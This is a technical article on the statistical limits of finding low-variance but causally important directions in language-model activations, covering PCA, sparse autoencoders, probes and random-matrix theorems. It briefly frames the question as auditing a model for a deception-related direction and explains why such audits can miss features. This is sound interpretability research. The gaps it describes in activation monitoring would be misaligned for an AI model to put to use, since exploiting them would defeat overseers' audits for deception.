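# Detection limits for low-variance but causally important directions in model activations

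## Activations, variance and causal effect

A neural network transforms its input in a series of layers. Each layer computes an activation, a vector of d numbers, for every input or, in a language model, for every token (a word or piece of a word). In GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model still used as a test case, d is 768; in the larger Mistral 7B, it is 4,096. The individual numbers rarely have a clear meaning, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal computations behind a network's behaviour, look for directions in the d-dimensional space. These are unit vectors along which the activation moves when the input has some property, called a feature. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, describes the idea that features correspond to directions as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others.

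Most methods for finding causally important directions start from a sample of activations, and they most easily find the directions along which the sample varies most. But activations can vary very little along a direction that still affects what the network does. If someone audits a model for signs of deception by searching for a related direction and finds none, the result is informative only if the search could have found such a direction. High-dimensional statistics has theorems about when such a search can succeed, but applying them requires defining "low variance" and "important" carefully.

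### Points, projections and interventions

Record the activations at one layer for n tokens and the result is n points in a space of d dimensions. Projecting a point on a direction v gives one number, and the variance along v is how much that number varies over the dataset. Many of the theorems depend on the sample size only through the ratio γ = d/n, which differs enormously from study to study. Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, analysed Mistral 7B with 8,192 tokens, so that γ was 0.5. Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, estimated the covariances of GPT-2 small from 20,000 token positions, a γ of about 0.04. When Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained dictionaries on the same model they used some 400 million activations, and γ was about two in a million.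 (Tokens from one text resemble each other, so the number of independent samples is smaller than these counts suggest.)

With roughly normal data, 8,192 samples are enough to measure the variance along a direction chosen in advance with a relative error of about √(2/n), or 1.6%. They may be too few to find an unusual direction by searching. In 4,096 dimensions there are so many directions that some will, by chance, show far more variance in the sample than they really have, and a truly unusual direction must stand out against the most extreme of these.

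Variance describes the data, but measuring causal effect requires an intervention because it depends on what the later layers do with the data. Researchers run the network on an input, change the activation along v, let the remaining layers finish, and compare the output with that of the unaltered run. They can add a multiple of v (steering), remove the component along v (ablation), or replace that component with the one from a run on another input (activation patching). Sensitivity is the causal effect per unit of change along the direction.

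A language model outputs a probability distribution over the next token, and a change in that output is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the distributions before and after. For a small step of length α along v, *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) approximates this divergence by (α²/2)·vᵀGv, where the matrix G depends on the current activation, and reports that the approximation closely tracks the measured change. Because G varies with the context, a single sensitivity for a direction is an average over inputs. The example below avoids this complication by using a single-number output and constant sensitivities.

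### A two-direction example

Let the output be y = 0.01·h_A + 100·h_B, where h_A and h_B are the projections of the activation on two orthogonal directions A and B. The projections vary independently around zero, h_A with variance 100 and h_B with variance 0.01.

| Direction | Variance | Standard deviation | Sensitivity | Typical effect on the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
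| B | 0.01 | 0.1 | 100 | 10 |

The typical effect of a direction is its standard deviation times its sensitivity. This is how far the output moves when the projection changes by one standard deviation. B's typical effect is a hundred times A's. However, A holds 99.99% of the variance of the activations (100 out of 100.01), so principal component analysis (PCA), which orders directions by variance, puts A first and B last. Keeping only the first component gives an explained variance of 99.99% but removes 99.99% of the variance of the output.

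The numbers are deliberately extreme, but the reversal also occurs in a real model. Quemy found that steering GPT-2 small along its eight highest-variance directions changed the output less than steering along random directions.

The measured effect of a direction depends on the intervention. Ablating each direction by setting its projection to its mean of zero typically changes the output by 0.1 for A and 10 for B, a ratio of 100. Moving the activation one unit along each direction changes the output by 0.01 for A and 100 for B, a ratio of 10,000. One unit is a tenth of a standard deviation for A but ten standard deviations for B, which is far outside the range that ordinary inputs produce. Steps of equal length therefore measure sensitivity, while ablation is closer to measuring the typical effect. If activations never vary along a direction, it has no typical effect, even if the output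 is very sensitive to it.

Salfati writes importance as variance times sensitivity and correctly notes that PCA captures only the variance. But if sensitivity is defined per unit of displacement, this product equals 1 for both A and B, and the hundredfold difference between them disappears. To keep the units consistent, one has to multiply the standard deviation by the sensitivity, or the variance by the sensitivity squared.

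### What PCA, sparse autoencoders and probes optimise

PCA finds the unit vector v that maximises vᵀΣv, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, then the best vector orthogonal to the first, and so on. The first k vectors also span the k-dimensional subspace that reconstructs the activations with the least squared error. Σ contains no information about how later layers use the activations, so if the two sensitivities in the example were swapped, making A the direction that matters, PCA would return the same vectors.

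A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rebuilds each activation from a few entries, called latents, of a learned dictionary that usually has many more entries than the activation has dimensions. In the standard form that Barez and colleagues give, training minimises ‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁, the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the latents' values z, which keeps most of them at zero. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that how much reconstructing a direction reduces squared error depends on the direction's variance. The penalty further disadvantages low-variance directions. If B has its own latent and λ = 1, the latent value that minimises the loss is h_B − 0.5 when h_B exceeds 0.5, and zero otherwise. Since h_B has a standard deviation of 0.1, the latent stays at zero until the projection reaches five standard deviations, which happens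 about three times in ten million. The projection onto A exceeds 0.5 on nearly half of all inputs, so a latent for A is active far more often, and the sensitivities again play no part in the calculation.

A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression trained on activations to predict a labelled property. It has an advantage over the other two methods because it is trained to minimise error on the labels. If the label is the sign of h_B, a probe can reach perfect accuracy by putting a large weight on B, despite B's tiny variance, although a penalty on large weights reduces this advantage. But a probe is just as accurate when the label is the sign of h_A, and its training doesn't reveal that the output hardly depends on A. Barez and colleagues note that an activation can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. Testing whether later layers use the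 information requires a separate intervention. A probe also requires somebody to have thought of the property beforehand, so that they can write the labels.

A compression method can be trained to account for causal effect. Quemy writes the training loss as δᵀMδ, where δ is the error of a compressed activation and M is a matrix that sets how much each direction counts. If M is the identity matrix, this is ordinary reconstruction error, and in the example dropping A adds 100 to the loss while dropping B adds 0.01. If M instead weights each direction by its squared sensitivity, the two values swap on the same data. For language models, Quemy derives M from the effect of small errors on the predicted distribution. The end-to-end SAEs of Braun and colleagues go further by inserting the reconstruction into the network and penalising the KL divergence of the final output. *Eliciting Latent Predictions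 from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) describes an earlier method, causal basis extraction, which keeps the orthogonal search of PCA but picks each direction by how much its removal degrades predictions. These methods need access to the rest of the network as well as the saved activations.

### Detection and recovery

The simplest statistical model of a hidden direction has a background variance of 1 in every direction except one, where the variance is 1 + β, and β is the spike strength. *Optimality and Sub-optimality of PCA for Spiked Random Matrices and Synchronization* (Perry, Wein and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes detection from recovery. Detection means telling data with a spike from data without one, with an error probability that goes to zero as the dimension grows. Recovery means estimating the direction with a correlation to the true one that stays above zero.

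This is a modest standard for recovery. Recovery can be measured by the overlap, the squared cosine between the estimated and the true direction. A random guess in 768 dimensions has an expected overlap of 1/768, so an overlap of 0.25 is far better than chance, but steering along such an estimate moves the activation only half as far along the true direction as intended and also moves it in other directions. A stricter standard, used in *Subexponential-Time Algorithms for Sparse PCA* (2019), requires the overlap to tend to 1. The same paper observes that in spiked models, reliable detection and recovery by the modest standard typically become possible in the same range of signal strengths. Detection is enough to learn that a model's activations contain some structure beyond noise, but removing or monitoring a particular feature requires recovery, and usually good recovery.

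### Three reasons for missing a direction

The first is too few samples. A direction with β = 0.2 in GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional activations has a true variance of 1.2. With 1,000 independent activations, sampling noise makes some directions look more than three times as variable as they are, which hides this one. PCA's detection threshold is β = √γ, where γ is the number of dimensions divided by the number of samples, so PCA begins to detect this direction at around 19,000 samples.

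A method can also miss a direction because the statistic it uses does not identify that direction. Suppose two independent features lie along orthogonal directions and each has variance 5. The variance is then 5 along every direction in their plane, so the covariance matrix does not single out the feature directions, and PCA returns an arbitrary pair of orthogonal axes even with infinitely many samples. Identifying the features' directions requires other information, such as labels, interventions or higher moments of the data. Sparse dictionaries have a similar problem, because different dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations equally well. Shi and colleagues therefore distinguish the claims that one can read a feature's value, that one has identified its direction, and that the network uses it. Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the next.

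Finally, the training objective may not reward keeping the direction. For example, even if we know direction B's variance and orientation perfectly, a one-component PCA will discard it because keeping A gives the smaller error.

More data helps only when the limit is a shortage of samples. Braun and colleagues found that doubling the training set of their ordinary SAEs, or enlarging the dictionary by two thirds, did not noticeably improve the trade-off between sparsity and the network's performance. Switching to the end-to-end objective cut the damage to the network's predictions to less than 45% of its previous level at the same number of active latents. This suggests that sample size was not what limited the ordinary SAEs, although the experiment did not track individual directions and so cannot show which ones they lacked.

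Failures of identification and failures of the objective are easy to confuse in practice because more data fixes neither. One way to tell them apart is to compare the loss of a solution that contains the true direction with the loss of the solution that training found. If the losses are equal, the failure is one of identification, because the objective does not distinguish between the two solutions. The objective is at fault if the solution with the true direction has a higher loss.

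### Low, lower, weak and rare

"Low variance" covers two situations. In the first, a feature adds a little variance to the background, so β is positive but small. For example, the direction might have variance 1.2 where its neighbours have 1. In the second, the direction has less variance than the background, as when some quantity stays nearly constant across inputs. Then β is negative, and a variance of 0.5 corresponds to β = −0.5. The spiked model covers both signs, but PCA ranks the two kinds differently. Given enough data, a direction of the first kind ranks at the top, while one of the second kind ranks at the bottom, which few people examine. Which kind B belongs to depends on the variance of the other directions. If they all have variance 1, then B has β = −0.99, but if they have variance 0.009, B's variance exceeds the background by a ninth.

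A small positive β can in turn have two quite different origins. Let a feature be present on a fraction p of the tokens (its firing rate), and let it then shift the activation by a background standard deviations along its direction (its strength). The variance it adds is

β = p(1 − p)a².

A feature present half the time with strength 0.2 adds 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.01 to the variance. A feature present on one token in ten thousand with strength 10 adds 0.0001 × 100, also 0.01 to within rounding. The covariance matrix is the same in both cases, so the two features are equally hard to detect with PCA.

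The weak and rare features otherwise have little in common. The weak feature is hard to detect in a single activation because its shift of 0.2 is lost in background variation five times as large, so detecting it requires averaging over many tokens. The rare feature is unmistakable whenever it occurs, provided the direction is known. In a million tokens it occurs about a hundred times, at around ten standard deviations, while the background along that direction is expected to pass five standard deviations on the same side less than once. Unlike the variance, the excess kurtosis distinguishes the two features. It is computed from fourth powers and measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are, and it is close to 1 along the rare feature's direction and practically zero along the weak one's. Sparse dictionaries exploit this kind of structure, which is why a variance threshold for PCA does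 not carry over to them. Their difficulty with the rare feature is instead a shortage of examples, since it occurs on average once in ten thousand tokens.

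## Theorems on PCA: when a weak direction disappears into sampling noise

Most of the theory about how many samples PCA needs comes from the spiked covariance model, which the statistician Iain Johnstone introduced in 2001. Activations in this model are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance

Σ = I + βxxᵀ,

where x is the hidden direction and β the spike strength. To generate such an activation, draw d independent standard normal numbers as the background and add √β·g·x, where g is one more standard normal number. The signal lies on a line while the background fills the whole space. With d = 4,096 and β = 1, the feature contributes one unit of variance and the background contributes 4,096.

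An analyst can only estimate Σ, using the sample covariance matrix S, which is the average of hhᵀ over the n recorded activations h. PCA returns the eigenvectors of S, and each eigenvector's eigenvalue is the sample variance along it. Whether PCA finds x depends on how much S differs from Σ.

### Pure noise

Suppose first that there is no hidden direction, so β = 0 and all d eigenvalues of Σ equal 1. The eigenvalues of S are still spread out. Each off-diagonal entry of S is the sample covariance of two independent coordinates, and its typical size is 1/√n. These entries are small, but every row has d − 1 of them, and their squares add up to about d/n = γ. Since the squared eigenvalues of S have the same sum as its squared entries, the eigenvalues have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about √γ.

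Vladimir Marchenko and Leonid Pastur worked out the full distribution in 1967. When d and n both grow with γ fixed, the eigenvalues fill the interval from (1 − √γ)² to (1 + √γ)² with density

f(λ) = √((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / (2πγλ),

where λ₋ and λ₊ are the two ends. (If n is smaller than d, a fraction 1 − 1/γ of the eigenvalues is also exactly zero, because n activations span at most n dimensions.) *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), a textbook, simulates the case d = 500 and n = 1,000, where the interval runs from 0.09 to 2.91. Anybody who looked at the sorted eigenvalues without this law in mind could easily conclude that the data had some low-dimensional structure, although every direction had the same variance.

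### The Baik–Ben Arous–Péché transition

Now let β be positive. It would be natural to expect the largest eigenvalue of S to rise a little for any β, and the top eigenvector to lean a little towards x. In high dimensions neither happens until β passes a critical value. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, proved this in 2005 for complex-valued normal data and conjectured the same critical value for real data, which Jinho Baik and Jack Silverstein confirmed a year later. In the limit of large d and n, the largest eigenvalue of S tends to

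(1 + β)(1 + γ/β) if β > √γ, and (1 + √γ)² otherwise.

The overlap between the top eigenvector and x tends to

(1 − γ/β²)/(1 + γ/β) if β > √γ, and 0 otherwise.

*Lecture notes on random matrix theory* (2026) derives both formulas and compares them with a simulated dataset of 2,000 dimensions. (*Mathematics of Data Science* has γ/β² in the denominator of the overlap too, a misprint that makes no difference when β = 1.)

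With β = 1 and γ = 0.5 (for example, 4,096 dimensions and 8,192 samples), the threshold is √0.5, or 0.71, so PCA detects the direction. The top eigenvalue is 2 × 1.5 = 3, just above the noise edge of 2.91, and the overlap is 0.5/1.5 = 1/3. So even when a direction has twice the variance of every other direction, PCA's estimate of it is off by 55 degrees. Doubling the number of samples raises the overlap to 0.6, and an overlap of 0.9 requires 19 samples per dimension. In the textbook's simulations at the same γ, one eigenvalue was clearly separated from the noise at β = 1.5, but at β = 0.5 the eigenvalue histogram was indistinguishable from that of pure noise.

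The direction in this example has a true variance of only 2, well inside the range that pure noise covers. Sampling noise also raises the direction's eigenvalue, from 2 to 3, and detection depends on whether this inflated value exceeds the edge, the largest variance that noise alone produces. So a feature can be detectable even when its true variance is below the edge.

The limits apply to very large matrices. Baik and colleagues showed that in finite samples, a separated eigenvalue fluctuates by an amount proportional to 1/√n, while the edge of the noise fluctuates less, in proportion to n^(−2/3). With 8,192 samples in 4,096 dimensions, the eigenvalue at 3 moves by about 0.02 from one dataset to another, so its gap of 0.09 from the edge is visible. With 1,000 samples in 500 dimensions, it moves by about 0.06, and the same gap is easy to miss.

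### Why the threshold is at √γ

Baik and colleagues wrote that their critical value came out of the details of the computation and that they had no intuitive reason for it. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2009), in *The eigenvalues and eigenvectors of finite, low rank perturbations*, supplied one. Let λ₁, …, λ_d be the eigenvalues that the sample covariance would have without the feature. A new eigenvalue λ can appear above them only if it solves

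(1/d)·Σᵢ λᵢ/(λ − λᵢ) = 1/β.

The factor 1/d comes from the random direction x, whose squared component along each eigenvector of the noise is about 1/d. The left side is close to zero when λ is far above the noise eigenvalues, and it grows as λ falls towards their upper edge. A weak feature makes the right side, 1/β, large, so its λ has to lie close to the edge. But the Marchenko–Pastur density shows that the noise eigenvalues thin out near the edge, so the left side reaches only 1/√γ there. If 1/β is larger than this, the equation has no solution outside the noise.

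The formulas have a simpler explanation. Along x the sample has variance of about 1 + β. The projection on x also correlates slightly, by chance, with the projection on each of the other d − 1 directions, and the squares of these sample covariances sum to about (1 + β)γ. PCA picks the direction of greatest sample variance, and tilting away from x towards these chance correlations increases that variance. By standard perturbation theory the increase is the sum of squares divided by the difference in variance, or (1 + β)γ/β. Adding this to 1 + β gives (1 + β)(1 + γ/β), which happens to be the exact limit. The tilt reduces the overlap by about (1 + β)γ/β², which agrees with the exact formula when γ is small. For small β, this reduction reaches 1 at about β = √γ, where the estimate no longer correlates with x.

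Above the threshold, the estimated direction lies at a random position on a cone around x. Inverting the eigenvalue formula shows that a top eigenvalue of 3 at γ = 0.5 implies β = 1, and therefore an overlap of 1/3. *Mathematics of Data Science* notes that one can correct the eigenvalue this way, but that it's unclear how to improve the estimated direction without prior knowledge about x.

### How many samples PCA needs

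The condition β > √(d/n) is the same as n > d/β², so the required sample size grows in proportion to the dimension and to the inverse square of the spike strength. The figures in the following table are original calculations from the formulas above, for d = 4,096.

| Samples n | γ | Upper edge of the noise | Detection threshold for β | β for an overlap of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 8 | 14.7 | 2.8 | 73 |
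| 8,192 | 0.5 | 2.91 | 0.71 | 5.4 |
| 4.1 million | 0.001 | 1.064 | 0.032 | 0.10 |
| 4.1 billion | 0.000001 | 1.002 | 0.001 | 0.0032 |

The second row uses the dimension and sample size of Salfati's analysis of Mistral 7B. If the background were uniform, PCA could not have found a feature that raised the variance along its direction by 70%.

For small β, the overlap above the threshold is close to 1 − n_c/n, where n_c = d/β² is the sample size at which detection begins. The overlap is about 0.5 at n = 2n_c and 0.9 at n = 10n_c. *Fluctuations of sample eigenvalues in a spiked covariance model with Haar-rotated spikes* (2026) observes that every fixed spike ends up above the threshold as the ratio of dimension to samples goes to zero, so any positive β in this model can be detected with enough samples.

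Rare features are where the numbers become forbidding. With firing rate p and strength a, β is about pa² when p is small, so PCA detects the feature only if

n > d/(p²a⁴).

With d = 4,096 and a = 10, PCA needs about 41 million tokens to detect a feature present on one token in ten thousand, and 410 billion if the feature is present on one token in a million. These are again original calculations. For GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, the figures are 7.7 million and 77 billion. Braun and colleagues trained their dictionaries on 400 million activations, which falls between the two.

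PCA needs a hundred times as many examples of a feature that is a hundred times rarer, because tokens without the feature add only noise to the covariance matrix. The 41 million tokens required for the more common feature contain about 4,100 occurrences of it, while the 410 billion required for the rarer one contain 410,000. Strength matters even more than rate, since doubling the strength a cuts the required sample by a factor of 16.

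The spiked model assumes that a feature's values are normally distributed. A feature that is either present or absent violates this assumption, but that matters little for PCA. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2012), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, treat the data matrix as noise plus a fixed signal matrix. If the noise is normal and independent, the detection threshold depends only on the signal's sum of squares, not on how the signal is distributed across samples. PCA therefore detects a hundred large shifts as easily as a million small ones with the same sum of squares.

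### What no test can detect

An overlap of zero describes only one eigenvector. *Informative Fisher Modes in Neural Networks* (2026) states, for a closely related model, that a vanishing overlap does not imply that every estimator fails. The remaining eigenvalues, or a better-chosen function of the raw activations, might still reveal the feature. Calling a direction undetectable at a given sample size requires a theorem about all possible tests.

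Onatski, Moreira and Hallin (2013), in *Asymptotic power of sphericity tests for high-dimensional data*, proved a detection limit for a direction about which nothing is known in advance. A test must decide whether the covariance is I or I + βxxᵀ with x unknown, which by symmetry is equivalent to drawing x uniformly at random. Below β = √γ, no test can make its false-alarm and miss probabilities both go to zero as the dimension grows. PCA's threshold for reliable detection is therefore the best possible in this setting.

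Perry, Wein and colleagues (2018), in *Optimality and sub-optimality of PCA I*, reach the same conclusion by a short argument that also covers other assumptions about x. Let P be the distribution of the whole dataset under pure noise, and Q its distribution when there is a spike in a random direction. Q is contiguous to P if every event whose probability goes to zero under P also has probability going to zero under Q. When Q is contiguous to P, any test whose probability of a false alarm goes to zero also has a probability of correctly detecting the spike that goes to zero.

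To establish contiguity, let L be the likelihood ratio of Q to P. For any event A, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

Q(A) ≤ √(E_P[L²]) · √(P(A)),

so it is enough that the average of L² under pure noise stays bounded as d grows. In the spiked model this average equals the mean of (1 − β²⟨x, x′⟩²)^(−n/2) over two independent random directions x and x′. Two random directions in d dimensions are nearly orthogonal, with a squared inner product of about 1/d. When γ is below 1, the mean then tends to

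1/√(1 − β²/γ),

which is finite for β < √γ and blows up at the threshold.

An inequality of Perry and colleagues relates the same quantity to a test's two error rates, which limits how well any test can do below the threshold. It implies that, in the limit of large d, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate can detect a spike at half the threshold at most 14% of the time, and one at nine tenths of the threshold at most 30% of the time.

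Some tests do beat guessing. The simplest adds up the sample variances of all the coordinates and reports a spike if the total is too high. The spike raises the expected total by β, while the total fluctuates by √(2γ), so at half the threshold this test detects the spike about 10% of the time at the same false-alarm rate. It doesn't locate the direction, and it requires knowing the background variance exactly, which nobody does for a real network. *Signal Detection in High Dimension* (Onatski, Moreira and Hallin, 2012) extended the analysis to several hidden directions. Earlier tests fell far short of the best achievable power, at least when there were few directions, but a likelihood-ratio test using all the sample eigenvalues came close to it.

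For positive β, recovery is also impossible below the threshold. No estimator of a uniformly random x keeps an overlap with x above zero as the dimension grows. A different method applied to the same data should therefore have the same limit. *A Random Matrix Theory of Masked Self-Supervised Regression* (2026) gives an example, a regression that predicts hidden coordinates of the data from the visible ones and also begins to pick up the spike at √(d/n).

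The theorem assumes that the data are normal and that the analyst has no information about x, which limits how much it settles for neural networks. A rare feature makes the data non-normal, so the 41 million tokens calculated above are a limit for PCA but not for methods that exploit heavy tails. Labels provide information about x, and knowing that x has only a few nonzero coordinates can also help. *The Algorithmic Phase Transition in Correlated Spiked Models* (Li, 2025) summarises results in which exhaustive searches over such directions succeed below PCA's threshold, though the time they take grows exponentially with the dimension. There is strong evidence, though no proof, that no fast algorithm can succeed below that threshold.

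Li's own result concerns adding a second dataset. Suppose the two datasets have independent noise, the same β and γ, and hidden directions with a cosine of ρ. Li's condition for a fast algorithm to succeed then simplifies to β > √(γ/(1 + ρ²)). At ρ = 0.9, this threshold is about a quarter lower than with one dataset. The result would not apply to two layers of one network recorded on the same text, because their background variation is far from independent.

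### Directions quieter than the background

When β is negative, the hidden direction appears at the bottom of the spectrum. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi proved that for γ < 1, the smallest eigenvalue drops below the noise eigenvalues when |β| exceeds √γ. The earlier formulas for the eigenvalue's position and the overlap also hold for negative β.

A direction whose variance is below the background is easier to estimate than one whose variance is above it by the same amount. With γ = 0.1, a spike of β = 0.5 gives an overlap of 0.5, while β = −0.5 gives 0.75. In the two-direction example, direction B has β = −0.99 against a background of 1, so the last principal component begins to align with it once the number of samples exceeds the dimension by 2%. Such a direction can therefore have almost no variance, strongly affect the output, and still be easy to find with PCA, if the analyst examines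 the last components instead of discarding them.

This approach fails when there are fewer samples than dimensions, because S then has d − n eigenvalues equal to zero, and a low-variance direction can't stand out among directions in which the sample has no variance.

PCA's threshold is also optimal for negative spikes if x is uniformly random, but it may not be if x has a known structure. Perry and colleagues studied directions whose coordinates all have the same absolute value and differ only in sign. They proved that no test does better than PCA for γ up to 1/3. Once γ reaches about 0.7, another test reliably detects some negative spikes below PCA's threshold, though it is too slow to be practical. Nothing suggests that a language model's features have this structure, so the result mainly shows that √γ is not a universal limit.

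### Uneven backgrounds

All the numbers so far are based on the assumption that the background has the same variance in every direction. Measured spectra show that the variance of activations differs between directions, which changes the detection limit in ways that a larger sample may not correct.

*Limit theorems for sample eigenvalues in a generalized spiked population model* (Bai and Yao, 2008) allows the background to have any set of variances. Let ℓ be the total variance along a hidden direction that is itself an eigenvector of Σ. Its sample eigenvalue separates from the rest if γ times the average of t²/(ℓ − t)² over the background variances t is below 1. If every t is 1, this reduces to β > √γ. Suppose instead that a tenth of the background directions have variance 4, the others have variance 1, and the feature's direction has variance 3. The average is then 1.8, so PCA needs 1.8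 samples per dimension, compared with 0.25 for a uniform background. Even with that many samples, in 4,096 dimensions the direction ranks behind about 410 directions with higher variance. As ℓ approaches one of the background variances, the required number of samples grows without limit.

For the same generalised model, *Asymptotic properties of Principal Component Analysis and shrinkage-bias adjustment* (2016) constructs estimators of the angle between a sample eigenvector and the true one, so this error can be estimated in practice.

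The situation is worse if x is not an eigenvector of the background. Suppose the background variances follow a semicircular distribution from 0.5 to 1.5, and a feature is added along a direction x unrelated to the background's eigenvectors. By the theorem of Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi, the top eigenvector of the true covariance matrix Σ has an overlap with x of 1 − 0.0625/β² if β exceeds 0.25, and of zero otherwise. At β = 0.2, the top eigenvector would therefore be unrelated to the feature even if an analyst knew Σ perfectly. An analyst who considered only the formula √γ would mistake this failure of identification for a shortage of data.

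Whitening can help if the background covariance C is known. Multiplying every activation by C^(−1/2) gives the background equal variance in every direction and changes the spike strength to β·xᵀC⁻¹x. A feature that adds 0.05 to the variance in directions where the background variance is 0.01 then has a strength of 5. But C must be estimated from activations that do not contain the feature, which requires already knowing where the feature occurs. Whitening with the covariance of all the data would also remove the feature's extra variance.

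A common alternative to the Marchenko–Pastur edge is to shuffle each coordinate separately across the samples, which destroys the correlations between coordinates. The components that count are those with more variance than the largest component of the shuffled data. This adapts the cutoff to the variances of the individual coordinates. However, the test detects any correlation, so in activations with many correlated features, a component can pass without being the direction of interest.

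### Correlated tokens and limited vocabularies

Tokens from one text are not independent samples. Ding and Yang (2019), in *Spiked separable covariance matrices and principal components*, analyse spikes in data whose samples are correlated. One matrix describes the covariance between coordinates, and another, B, describes the covariance between samples. They find the same type of transition.

A rough effective sample size follows from the argument about accidental correlations. If B has ones on its diagonal, the sample covariance of two unrelated coordinates has variance tr(B²)/n² instead of 1/n. When n is much larger than d, the threshold is therefore about √(d/n_eff), with

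n_eff = n²/tr(B²).

If every activation appears k times in the dataset, n_eff is n/k. If the correlation between tokens is 0.9 for neighbours, 0.81 at a distance of two and so on, n_eff is n/9.5, and the number of tokens required for the feature with p = 10⁻⁴ rises from 41 million to 390 million. These correlations are only an illustration, and the pattern in real text is surely more complicated. Taking a few tokens from each of many documents reduces the problem, but shuffling the tokens after collecting them doesn't help, because the sample still contains the same activations.

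Repetition can also impose a limit that no amount of text removes. Seddik (2026), in *How Does Attention Help?*, considers a model with a fixed vocabulary of V tokens, each with a fixed embedding vector. Half of the embeddings contain a signal vector and the other half its negative, and each also contains random noise, drawn once and then frozen. The data are weighted averages of the embeddings in short sequences. Since a token brings the same noise with it every time it occurs, collecting more sequences does not average the noise out. With δ = d/V, and with ρ now standing for the variance of the signal relative to that of the noise after averaging, PCA on unlimited data recovers the signal direction only if

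ρ > δ + √δ.

Above this threshold the overlap is 1 − δ/(ρ − δ)². GPT-2 small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so δ is 0.015 and the threshold is 0.14. At ρ = 0.2 the overlap would not exceed 0.55, however much text one collected. Using finitely many sequences adds a further threshold, and the loss of overlap from sampling multiplies the loss from the vocabulary.

Seddik's model describes the embedding table at the input of a network, with averaging weights that do not depend on the text. In deeper layers, a token's activation also depends on its context, so the same word has different background variation each time. The number of distinct contexts, which is vastly larger than the vocabulary, would replace V, and the permanent threshold would probably be much lower. This would not lower the threshold for the embeddings themselves, because the vocabulary is all the data available for them.

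## Theorems on sparse dictionaries and rare features

PCA's threshold is a limit for all methods only if the activations are normally distributed, and with a rare feature they are not. Along the feature's direction, most tokens follow the background's bell curve, while the fraction p that have the feature follow the same curve shifted by a. PCA uses only the variance that this shift adds. A method that analyzes tokens individually can also use the fact that these few tokens all lie far out on the same side.

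### Comparing tokens in pairs

Take two activations in 4,096 dimensions from a background with variance 1 in every direction. Their inner product is the sum of 4,096 products of independent standard normal numbers, so it averages zero and has a standard deviation of √4,096 = 64. If both tokens have the feature, the inner product also contains the product of the two shifts, a². (The cross terms between shift and background average zero and widen the spread only a little, to 70 at a = 20.)

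At a = 10, the shared part is 100, or 1.6 standard deviations. About one background pair in 17 reaches that value by chance, so a pair with this shared part barely stands out. At a = 20, the shared part is 400, or just over six standard deviations. Only about one background pair in five billion reaches that value by chance.

Suppose the stronger feature is present on one token in ten thousand and an analyst has 100,000 tokens. About ten of them contain the feature. These form 45 pairs, roughly half of which have an inner product above 400, compared with about one of the five billion other pairs. The ten tokens therefore stand out as a cluster. Their average consists of the shift, with a squared length of 400, and leftover noise, with a squared length of about 410, so its overlap with the true direction is about 0.5. This estimate is good enough to find further tokens with the feature, which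 project onto it at around 14 standard deviations, and the analyst can add them to the average. PCA needs 2.6 million tokens to begin detecting the same feature.

Clustering's advantage over PCA grows when the feature is a hundred times rarer. Clustering needs about ten million tokens, which again contain about ten occurrences of the feature, while PCA would need 26 billion. About ten thousand background pairs now exceed 400 by chance, but they are scattered across the sample, and it is practically impossible for even three background tokens to all pair up with one another. The sample clustering needs therefore grows roughly as 1/p, while the sample PCA needs grows as 1/p².

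PCA uses the same inner products as clustering, since the nonzero eigenvalues of the sample covariance matrix equal those of the matrix of all pairwise inner products divided by n. But PCA includes billions of small chance values, which together can obscure the few large ones, while clustering discards the small values first.

This calculation is a heuristic, not a theorem, and its assumptions are favourable to detection. Real tokens share many common features, which also produce large inner products. Repeated phrases produce nearly identical activations, so a search for clusters would find those activations first. An uneven background also makes detection harder, because for a given total variance, the spread of the inner products is smallest when the variance is equal in all directions.

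### A direction with no trace in the covariance

In *Learning from higher-order correlations, efficiently*, Székely, Bardone and colleagues (2023) studied how much can be learned from non-normality alone. In their spiked cumulant model, an activation is a normal background plus √β·g·x, as in the spiked covariance model, but g is not normal. In their experiments, g is +1 or −1 with equal probability. They then shrink the activations along x to return the variance there to exactly 1.

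With β = 10, the projection on x falls into two narrow groups around −0.95 and 0.95, each with a standard deviation of 0.3. The groups are obvious in a plot of the data along x. But the covariance matrix is the identity, so PCA cannot identify x even with unlimited data. The lowest-order statistics that differ from those of pure noise are of fourth order.

For this model, Székely and colleagues proved that no test is reliable if the number of samples n grows more slowly than the dimension d. Their proof uses the average squared likelihood ratio, as Perry and colleagues did. About d samples seem to be enough in principle, since in small simulations a search through all directions with coordinates of ±1 abruptly started to succeed when n reached the order of d.

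That search takes exponential time. If the low-degree conjecture holds, algorithms that run in time polynomial in d need on the order of d² samples. In 4,096 dimensions, that is about 17 million samples instead of 4,096, ignoring constant factors. Roughly, the conjecture is that no polynomial-time algorithm can separate two distributions if no polynomial of slowly growing degree in the data can. It has not been proved in general, but it agrees with what is known about many standard problems. Once n is well above d², a simple test works. It computes a fourth-order polynomial in each activation and compares the result with a cutoff.

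Székely and colleagues came close to this limit with two-layer neural networks trained to tell whether an activation came from pure noise or from the spiked distribution. The networks needed a number of samples proportional to d when the spike was in the covariance, and proportional to d² when it was only in the higher moments. Random-feature models, which keep their random first layer and train only the output weights, did no better than guessing in the higher-moment case even with d² samples. With that much data they can fit only quadratic functions of the activation, and the difference between the two distributions is of fourth order. Unlike an SAE, the networks had labels for the two distributions.

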